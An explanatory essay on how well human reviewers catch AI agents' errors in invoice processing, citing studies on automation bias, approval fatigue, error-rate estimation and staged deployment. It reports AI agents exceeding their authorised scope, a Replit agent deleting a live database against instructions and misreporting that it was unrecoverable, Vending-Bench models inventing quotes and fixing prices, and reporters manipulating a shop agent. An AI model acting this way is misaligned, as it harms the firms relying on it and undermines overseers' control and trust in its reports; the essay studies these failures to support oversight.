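An average can also show synergy that no individual achieves. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who ordered stock with help from a language model did better than people who had only a conventional mathematical method, and better than full automation. The study also examines whether the model improved people's decisions, or whether weak decision-makers copied it while strong ones ignored it. Suppose one purchasing manager earns the firm €100,000 alone, another earns €60,000, and the agent earns €80,000. If the weaker manager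 copies the agent and the stronger one ignores it, they average €90,000, which is more than the €80,000 earned by the agent or averaged by the managers alone. But neither manager earns more with the agent than the better of the two would earn alone. The firm could get the same result by having the agent place the weaker manager's orders and letting the stronger manager work without it.

The 2024 and 2026 analyses compared combinations of people and AI with the average person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations did worse, even though this is an easier standard than the best choice for each individual.

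### What accuracy scores leave out

These averages give a firm reason not to assume that two judgements are better than one. To learn what works best on its own invoices, it has to test people alone, the agent alone and the two together. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised comparisons of all three because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work. Small differences take many cases to detect. The American subsidiary would need about 8,000 invoices in each group, with the right answer known for every one, to have an 80 per cent chance of telling an error rate of 4.8 per cent from one of 3.9 per cent.

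Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worth including people who make the average decision worse if they prevent rare but very costly errors, a benefit that even a good test of accuracy can miss. Suppose the subsidiary's agent makes 100 small errors a month at $200 each, and in one month out of 20 also causes a $3 million loss. The expected loss is $20,000 plus $150,000, or $170,000 a month. A clerk who checks all 10,000 invoices costs $40,000 a month and, by wrongly overruling the agent, raises the number of small errors to 150. If the clerk also prevents half of the large losses, the expected monthly total is $40,000 + $30,000 + $75,000, or $145,000. The combination is less accurate than the agent alone but saves the firm $25,000 a month. The firm breaks even if the clerk prevents one large loss in three.

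A short experiment would show only the extra small errors. If one case in 1,000 could lead to disaster, a participant who sees 30 cases has about a 3 per cent chance of meeting one. Requiring approval could therefore still be justified despite the poor average results, if reviewers catch the rare disasters. But a payment cap could prevent the same $3 million loss whether or not anyone notices the error, so the gap in the evidence helps people who favour limits at least as much as those who favour approval.

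Accuracy scores also do not measure accountability or customers' trust. Among the savings bank's 137 customers, decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker and AI together than from AI alone, according to HEC Paris, the business school where two of the researchers work. But customers might follow the advice just as readily if the banker had made it worse.

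## Whether reviewers catch an agent's errors, and which designs help them

A clerk can prevent a rare $3 million loss only by noticing that the proposal behind it is wrong, and there is little evidence on how often reviewers of today's agents notice such errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) examines the firms that develop the most advanced AI and now leave much of their research to agents. At these firms, software monitors the agents and passes a few suspicious cases to people. Outside testers have checked that software by planting known faults in agents' work, but nobody has published a similar test of the people. Other firms have to rely on experiments with older software, collections of failures, and users' accounts of their own habits.

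### Trusting the machine, or the first answer

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias with 27 radiologists. Each graded 50 mammograms and saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share of correct grades fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

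The Transmitter describes another study, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that helps detect cancer. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. It may have reassured them when it found nothing. A clerk may likewise look less closely at an invoice that the agent hasn't flagged.

Paying people to be right may do little to help them catch an AI's errors. In July 2026 Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro released five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. The AI suggestions they saw were deliberately wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the suggestions made people far less willing to admit ignorance. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Rewards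 for right answers and penalties for wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly. The experiments show how badly wrong advice can mislead people, but they don't measure how often this happens with real agents, which are usually right.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, is a related problem that also occurs without machines. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it influenced the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the estate agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. A clerk who first sees a proposal to pay €20,000 for the valves might also stay close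 to that figure while believing that they had based their decision on the documents.

### Analysts who followed their agent 86 per cent of the time

People can also anchor on an agent's arguments. On 27 October 2026 Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper on an Anthropic trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked with Claude Code. The analysts had to judge whether an advisory programme for farms was effective and whether a fictional cooperative should expand it. Their analysis included four choices, each between two reasonable methods, such as whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost.

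A coin toss decided which option each agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* explains that the agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and give it up if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Across the four choices, the rate ranged from 81 per cent for the scope of the evaluation to 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

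On average, analysts picked the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if the agents had had no influence. Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed.

The analysts often didn't notice this influence, or didn't mention it. Afterwards, 77 per cent used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent said where it came from. In the final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

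The agents had less influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured something else. TecnoAndroid reports that, in one-sided tests, this effect was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for the analysts' characteristics (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that by then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold for how much the programme had to achieve. A firm might similarly protect its clerks by giving them a definite rule, such as paying only for what the warehouse has counted.

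Both options in each choice were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent hadn't missed an error. The trial shows how much a person's decision can depend on the agent's preference, but not how often reviewers catch errors. It covered only one task, and the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences.

### Why a better agent can make reviewers careless

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, roughly as airport staff search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In the invoice example, one proposal in a hundred is wrong. Checking payments is a different task from searching images, so the percentages won't carry over, but the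 pattern probably will.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. He gave some of them recommendations from an AI system and randomly varied its quality. Recruiters with the better system were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to simply select the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the worse system learned to work with it and improved. These effects came mostly from experienced recruiters.

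The model of formal and real authority predicts this, since a reviewer has less to gain from checking a better agent's work. A detection rate that a firm measured with last year's agent may therefore not hold for this year's, though that doesn't mean the firm should buy a worse agent.

### Fatigue and lost practice

A reviewer who cares about errors may still get tired of requests. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders from their medical records software. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept one, and they were also less likely to accept reminders they had seen before. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways. The clinicians could also get rid of a reminder by ignoring it, whereas the quickest way to get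 rid of a request at an approval gate is to approve it.

Reviewers can also lose skills that they no longer practise. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. This wasn't a randomised experiment either, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Still, it suggests that a clerk who has spent months approving matched invoices might be worse at checking them when the agent is switched off.

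### Evidence from present-day agents

Most of the evidence on reviewers of language-model agents comes from programming. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. The agents had erased drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of cases involved damage that nobody could fully repair.

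Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36 per cent. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often by turning on "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the approval request didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

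In most of the 105 reports, nobody was reviewing the agent's proposals, so those cases don't count as errors a reviewer missed. Users had often given up on review because it meant answering hundreds of requests in a session. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The reports also can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch errors, because people rarely write publicly about bad commands they stopped.

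In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they deal with such requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What practitioners reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 48% |
| Skim requests | 34% |
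| Approve by default | 21% |
| Have become less careful over time | 34% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 77% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 64% |

These are volunteers' self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more of them have become less careful than admit it. The last two rows are more encouraging, since many people seem to check some requests more carefully than others. This is sensible if they can tell which requests are dangerous, but it wouldn't help against a fake invoice that looks like every other bill from the same supplier.

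Developers' own data also show that people usually agree with agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Users should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not establish approval fatigue, although it is often taken as evidence of it. The clerk in the invoice example catches 60 per cent of the errors and still approves about 97 per cent of all proposals. A clerk who rejected the same number at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about 3 per cent of the errors.

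### From programming to finance and purchasing

Review may work differently in an accounts department than in programming. A clerk can compare the agent's proposed payment with a purchase order and a delivery record, and an amount in euros is easier to understand than a line of code. The clerk also doesn't usually need the payment for their own work, whereas a programmer is both the agent's user and its reviewer, so every refusal delays the programmer's own project.

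But mistakes in code are often easier to undo than mistaken payments. Invoices are also more repetitive than programming tasks, so boredom may be worse, and a wrong bank account number looks no more suspicious than a right one. Fatigue and falling vigilance therefore probably affect finance and purchasing too. Unreadable commands should be less of a problem if the clerk sees the original documents. The 36 per cent and 93 per cent figures cannot be applied directly to invoices.

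### Making reviewers decide first

One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. The clerk would open the valve invoice, the order and the delivery record, enter €18,400, and only then see the agent's proposal to pay €20,000. Because the two amounts differ, the clerk would recheck the documents.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to interrupt quick agreement with an AI. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding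 an explanation did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Another reason for caution is that, in the Anthropic trial, analysts who had already stated a preference gave it up in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued against it. Deciding first may therefore work better if the clerk sees only that the answers differ, and must recheck the documents before reading the agent's reasons.

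The main drawback is time, since a clerk who works out each answer independently saves little by having an agent. A firm could use the method only for flagged invoices. If the clerk already has six minutes for each of the 500 flagged invoices a month, deciding first may add little time.

Questioning reviewers when they approve something takes fewer resources. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking what evidence would change their mind or what assumption their approval rests on. For a changed bank account, the clerk could be required to enter how they confirmed the change and the name of the person at the supplier who answered the phone. The clerk can't supply that kind of fact without checking. General questions seem easier to answer by habit, and after fifty invoices a clerk would probably paste in the same sentence every time.

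### Approving a plan or seeing its consequences

If an agent takes 20 steps per invoice, the clerk could approve its plan once instead of approving each step. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this approach in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). They had 248 people use a language-model agent for everyday tasks, including credit card payments and flight bookings, and varied how much the users took part in planning and execution. The agents did well when the plan was good and users took part in execution where necessary. But users tended to trust plans that merely seemed plausible.

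Mitchell and colleagues report a similar habit among experienced programmers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. An agent may depart from its plan or encounter something the plan doesn't cover, so approving a plan should authorize only the actions listed in it, and other software should stop the agent if it tries anything else. A few checks during the task may also help. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end.

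Another design shows reviewers what an action would change instead of the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a holding area. It interrupts the agent only when the agent tries to read something sensitive, such as a stored password, because nobody can undo a leak. At the end, the user sees a list of the files the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes.

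They tested the design on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage when the system showed it the results of its commands, and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed consistent with the task, so the agent left them, but they stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time, as often as before, and needed less input from users. The design gives users a chance to reject harmful changes, but these results don't show whether users would recognise the harm in the three cases the agent missed.

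A payment system could do something similar by holding the day's payments until the afternoon. The clerk would then see the total for each supplier and, next to it, any amount above the value of the goods delivered. Suppliers whose bank accounts had changed would be at the top. For the valve supplier, the screen would show that the total is €1,600 more than the firm owes. This would delay payments by a few hours and take some work to connect the systems. A bad payment can be as easy to miss in a long list as in a stream of separate requests, so the order of the list matters.

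### Fewer requests, better chosen

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent products it examined ask for approval while the agent works. Wang and colleagues argue that every common way to reduce these requests has a drawback. If users click "always allow", the agent's permissions grow, and nothing later reduces them. A closed-off environment, such as the one that cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 per cent, restricts what the agent can do. Software could also estimate the risk of each action and ask only about the dangerous ones, but they found no product that did this as of April 2026.

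A second language model can help choose which cases a person reviews, but an attacker who can mislead the agent with hidden instructions may also mislead the second model. Pistillo and colleagues note that a monitoring model can have the same blind spots as the agent it monitors. A fixed rule that sends every new bank account to a clerk has neither weakness, but it also sends the clerk many harmless cases.

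Fewer requests should help reviewers stay vigilant as well as reduce fatigue. In the earlier example of supervision by exception, the flags picked out 500 invoices that contained 70 of the month's 100 errors. A clerk who reviews only those invoices finds something wrong in 14 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent. If clerks resemble Wolfe's volunteers, they'll miss a smaller share of the errors they see. The example assumed a detection rate of 60 per cent for both flagged invoices and all invoices, so it may have understated the benefit of good flags. The clerk would still miss the 30 errors in the unflagged invoices.

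Firms should also be careful about letting software learn from past approvals. If a clerk has approved 50 payments to a supplier in a row, the software might stop requesting approval for that supplier. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not a preference. It would be safer for the software to suggest a new rule and for someone to decide on it separately from the queue of waiting invoices.

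### Explanations that make checking easier

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that, on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Many designers hope explanations will help reviewers catch more errors, but an agent can write a fluent reason for paying €20,000 as easily as for paying €18,400, and the analysts in the Anthropic trial readily repeated their agents' arguments.

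*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze alone. When checking the explanation took nearly as much effort as solving the maze, people had little reason to use it.

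For an invoice, a useful explanation would therefore show the line for 460 valves in the warehouse's record next to the line for 500 in the invoice. As at any approval gate, both lines should come from the original systems. A paragraph saying that the documents are consistent would be worse than no explanation if it persuaded the clerk not to open them.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

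Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better screens alone can solve the problem. They argue that agents take over the work that keeps people skilled and alert, and leave them to watch. As the agent improves, people practise less, and they are least prepared for the rare cases where their help matters most. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that poor review could make later review worse, though they present this as a possibility that no one has measured. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well, and train later versions on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make later reviewers even less likely to look closely.

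Several of their remedies don't depend on how alert the reviewer is at the time. A firm can enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without an agent. It can also remove targets that reward fast approval and make sure reviewers don't benefit from the proposals they approve.

Critics can reply that a firm should care about how many errors get through, not how well its clerks detect them. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2 per cent of cases and the clerk catches 60 per cent of them, so 0.8 per cent get through. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the clerk's detection rate falls to 20 per cent, only 0.4 per cent get through, half as many as before. Some of the evidence for lasting harm is also weak. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own accounts of losing focus and on an early study of brain activity in people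 who wrote essays with a language model.

This reply is convincing for frequent, independent errors, but it also weakens the case for keeping the clerk. The clerk's review now prevents only $2 of loss per invoice, at $2,000 per error, and still costs about $5. The firm would do better to drop routine review and spend the money on limits or on the cases that need judgement. Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument for rare faults that affect thousands of invoices, because a long run of good months makes the agent look safer but doesn't prepare anyone for such a fault.

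### What a firm should measure

A firm can measure the detection rate most directly by planting errors. It adds wrong proposals to the clerk's queue, such as a duplicate invoice, a changed bank account or a bill for goods that never arrived, and counts how many the clerk stops. Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they work. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, or face sanctions.

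The payment system must recognise planted proposals and refuse to pay them if the clerk approves one. The test also needs enough planted proposals to estimate the detection rate usefully. If the clerk catches 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. If the clerk catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 30 to 50 per cent. In the original invoice example, review pays for itself only at a detection rate above about 25 per cent, so only the larger test would show that review is worth its cost.

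Planting 100 errors in one month would double the number of errors the clerk sees, which might make the clerk more attentive. Planting 20 a month for five months would disturb the work less. Even then, people who know about the tests may look harder than usual, so the firm should treat the result as an upper estimate. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work to improve it. A clerk who can lose a bonus for missing planted errors may block every unusual invoice.

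The firm therefore also needs to count the correct proposals that the clerk blocks. It should plant errors of different kinds and sizes, and record both the share of errors the clerk catches and the share of the potential loss the clerk prevents. Planted errors can't reveal problems that nobody has thought of, so a second person should check a random sample of approved payments against the original documents, without seeing the first clerk's decision.

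Review times can give an early warning. If clerks take less and less time while their approval rate stays the same, or spend no longer on a complicated invoice than on a simple one, they may have stopped reading. They may also have become more skilled, so the firm should compare review times with how many planted errors the clerks catch. Once or twice a year, it could have clerks process a batch of invoices without the agent to find out whether they still can.

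Finally, the firm should measure how long it takes to stop the agent after someone notices a problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In that time, the subsidiary's agent would process about 150 invoices. If a fault caused errors in all of them, the delay alone could cost $300,000.

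## Whether an agent's error rate can be known before it is given authority

A firm can plant errors to measure how many its clerks catch, but the review formula also depends on p, the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong. The firm can estimate p by running the agent on old invoices whose correct treatment it knows and counting the mistakes. This works reasonably well for common mistakes. For rare ones, the firm may need more invoices than it will ever have, and the agent would have to stay the same while the firm collected them.

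### What an estimate needs

The test invoices have to resemble the ones the agent will process. In the routing example, the agent's error rate was 4.8 per cent overall but 30 per cent on the unusual tenth of invoices. Suppose staff build a test from last year's files and leave out most of the disputed bills because nobody could agree on the right answer. If only 2 per cent of the test invoices are unusual, the agent's error rate on the test will be about 2.6 per cent, little more than half the rate the firm will see in use. A test built from old files also can't include kinds of fraud that haven't been invented yet.

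An error rate measured in a test will hold afterward only if the agent keeps behaving the same way. Its behavior may change if the supplier changes the model or the firm takes on new vendors with unfamiliar invoices. The firm also has to decide whether it counts as an error when the agent exceeds its authority but makes a correct payment.

### What 300 invoices without an error show

Suppose the agent handles n test invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time:

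(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 invoices without an error, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. The American subsidiary's agent has that error rate, so it would pass a test of 300 invoices about one time in 20.

The table applies the rule to some of the earlier examples.

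| What the firm wants to show | Clean record needed | Time at 10,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 invoice in 100 is wrong | 300 invoices | Less than a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 240 is wrong, so routine review no longer pays | 720 invoices | A day and a half |
| Fewer than 1 in 200,000 causes a $3 million loss | 600,000 invoices | 5 years |
| A fault that spoils every invoice has less than a 1% chance of occurring in any month | 300 months | 25 years |

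The first two rows are practical. At six minutes per invoice, a clerk could establish the right answers for 720 invoices in 72 hours. But a good agent can easily fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of one in 500 would process all 720 without a mistake only about 24 per cent of the time. A firm should therefore expect a few errors and estimate a range for the true rate. Three errors in 300 invoices, for example, are consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent.

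The last row is much worse because a fault that affects every invoice gives the firm only one observation a month, however many invoices it pays. Even weakly correlated errors make a record less informative. With the correlation of 0.01 used earlier, 10,000 invoices provide about as much information about the error rate as 100 independent ones.

### Agents in charge of real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, put an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers and asked Andon Labs' staff to fill the fridge. It lost money. It priced metal cubes below cost and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that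 didn't exist. After an employee questioned giving a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced the end of discount codes, then offered them again within days.

A test of a few hundred sales would probably have revealed most of these habits, but perhaps not the agent's claim to customers on 1 April 2025 that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not establish what triggered this, and probably no one would have thought to test for it.

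Anthropic's follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, better tools and new machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager was a poor check on the first agent because both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots.

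The improvement is hard to credit to the agent alone, because its customers, Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of pressing it for discounts. But when Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the system, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An error rate measured with one group of customers may therefore not hold for another. People still approved every purchase in the second phase, so the results don't show how the agent would have done with full authority.

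Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines, none of which made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff. In 2026 the company's founders signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Five months later, $60,000 was left. If the rent came out of the budget, it would explain $37,500 of the $40,000 decline, so the balance is weak evidence about the quality of Luna's decisions.

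In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The clerk could ignore the request, but a payment system would act on the same kind of error in an invoice.

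A short trial can give a very different impression. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks of a Stockholm café where Andon Labs gave an agent full operational authority. Like the shops, the café is a single case, and all of them had staff close by. Such trials are useful for revealing unexpected kinds of failure, but they can't show how often those failures will occur elsewhere.

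### Simulated businesses

Simulations can repeat the same year many times at little cost. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged just under $5,500. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

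Five runs are enough for a rough comparison of averages but not to rule out a high risk of bankruptcy. An agent that avoids bankruptcy in all five could still have up to a 45 per cent chance of going bankrupt in a year. This figure comes from the exact equation because the approximation 3/n is too rough for small n.

An agent can also score well while behaving in ways that a firm would count as failure. In a multi-agent version of the simulation, where agents compete, Opus 5 invented rival quotes to bargain with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It also joined in price fixing, after noting at one point that this could break American competition law. A firm that defined an error as a loss of profit would have recorded much of this as success.

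New versions don't improve steadily, either. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all used deceptive business practices in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than Opus 4.7. One likely reason for the lower earnings is that, at its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much text while working, so it had to condense its notes more than twice as often and may have lost details. It did much better at a lower setting. Within two weeks, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's newer model had slipped back towards the earlier misconduct. A firm with a good record using Opus 4.8 could not have assumed that the newer model would behave as well.

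*Magentic Marketplace* (Microsoft, 2025) simulates a whole market instead of a single firm. Some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses, such as restaurants competing for a dinner order. The simulation covers search, negotiation and payment. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers when given ideal search results, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave a quick reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. A trial of the manufacturer's purchasing agent with three valve suppliers might therefore reveal little about how it would choose among a hundred. Microsoft published the code, so a firm could run such tests with its own data.

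### The same agent at 50 and 80 per cent

Headline claims about agents' abilities often rest on a success rate too low for accounting work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long a task can be before a model succeeds only half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At an 80 per cent success rate, the figure falls to about 3 hours.

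METR fits a curve to its results that has this form:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and the success rate at 3 hours is 80 per cent, k is about 0.83. On that curve, the model would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of less than four minutes. It would fail about 1.5 per cent of six-minute tasks, and six minutes is the time the clerk needs for an invoice.

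These last figures are only an illustration. They extrapolate a curve far beyond the two points used to fit it, and they apply results from software projects to invoices. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. But the figures show why a firm can't infer an error rate of one in a hundred from an impressive result at 50 per cent reliability, and has to test at the level it needs.

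### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it online. After more than a week, he wrote that the agent had deleted his live database, with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could.

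Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and called it unacceptable. He said that Replit was automatically separating test databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Lemkin had been enthusiastic about the agent for days, but a week of good work doesn't rule out a high chance of disaster the next week. Replit's remedy was to limit what the agent could reach, which it could do without knowing how often the agent would ignore an instruction.

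The problem also affects large developers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, according to Reuters, that in 2026 agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded the scope their developers had authorised, and that OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests.

### Giving an agent authority in stages

Staged deployment lets a firm collect evidence about an agent's error rate while limiting what a mistake can cost. It usually begins with parallel running, in which the agent does real work but has no power to act on it. For example, an agent may process real invoices without being able to pay them, while a clerk handles the same invoices without seeing the agent's proposals. When the two differ, a second person works out who was right. That person should also check a sample of the invoices on which they agree,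 since both may have overlooked the same problem.

Parallel running uses the firm's own invoices, so it avoids much of the problem with test files. But people don't react to an agent that can't act. Anthropic's employees pressed Claudius for discounts because it could grant them. A firm that had only compared Claudius's proposed prices with a shopkeeper's would not have seen this pressure.

The next stage is real authority with a low cap. The rule of three offers one way to set it. Suppose the subsidiary wants to be 95 per cent confident that the expected loss is no more than $5 per invoice, and that an error can cost no more than the payment itself. After n invoices without an error, the error rate could still be 3/n, so the cap should be no higher than:

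5 ÷ (3/n) = 5n/3 dollars

| Invoices without an error | Error rate could still be | Highest cap per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | $500 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | $2,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | $20,000 |

A mistake doesn't have to end the trial. If the agent makes one error in 1,200 invoices, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the cap falls from $2,000 to about $1,300. But the trial is not valid if the firm discards the record after an error and starts a new count, because even an agent that gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong will, on average, produce a run of 300 correct ones within about 2,000 invoices, or four working days.

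The calculation also assumes that the agent is as reliable with large payments as with small ones. An agent that has only paid invoices for office supplies under $500 has no record with machinery contracts. The firm should therefore keep running the agent in parallel on larger invoices and raise the cap based on those results.

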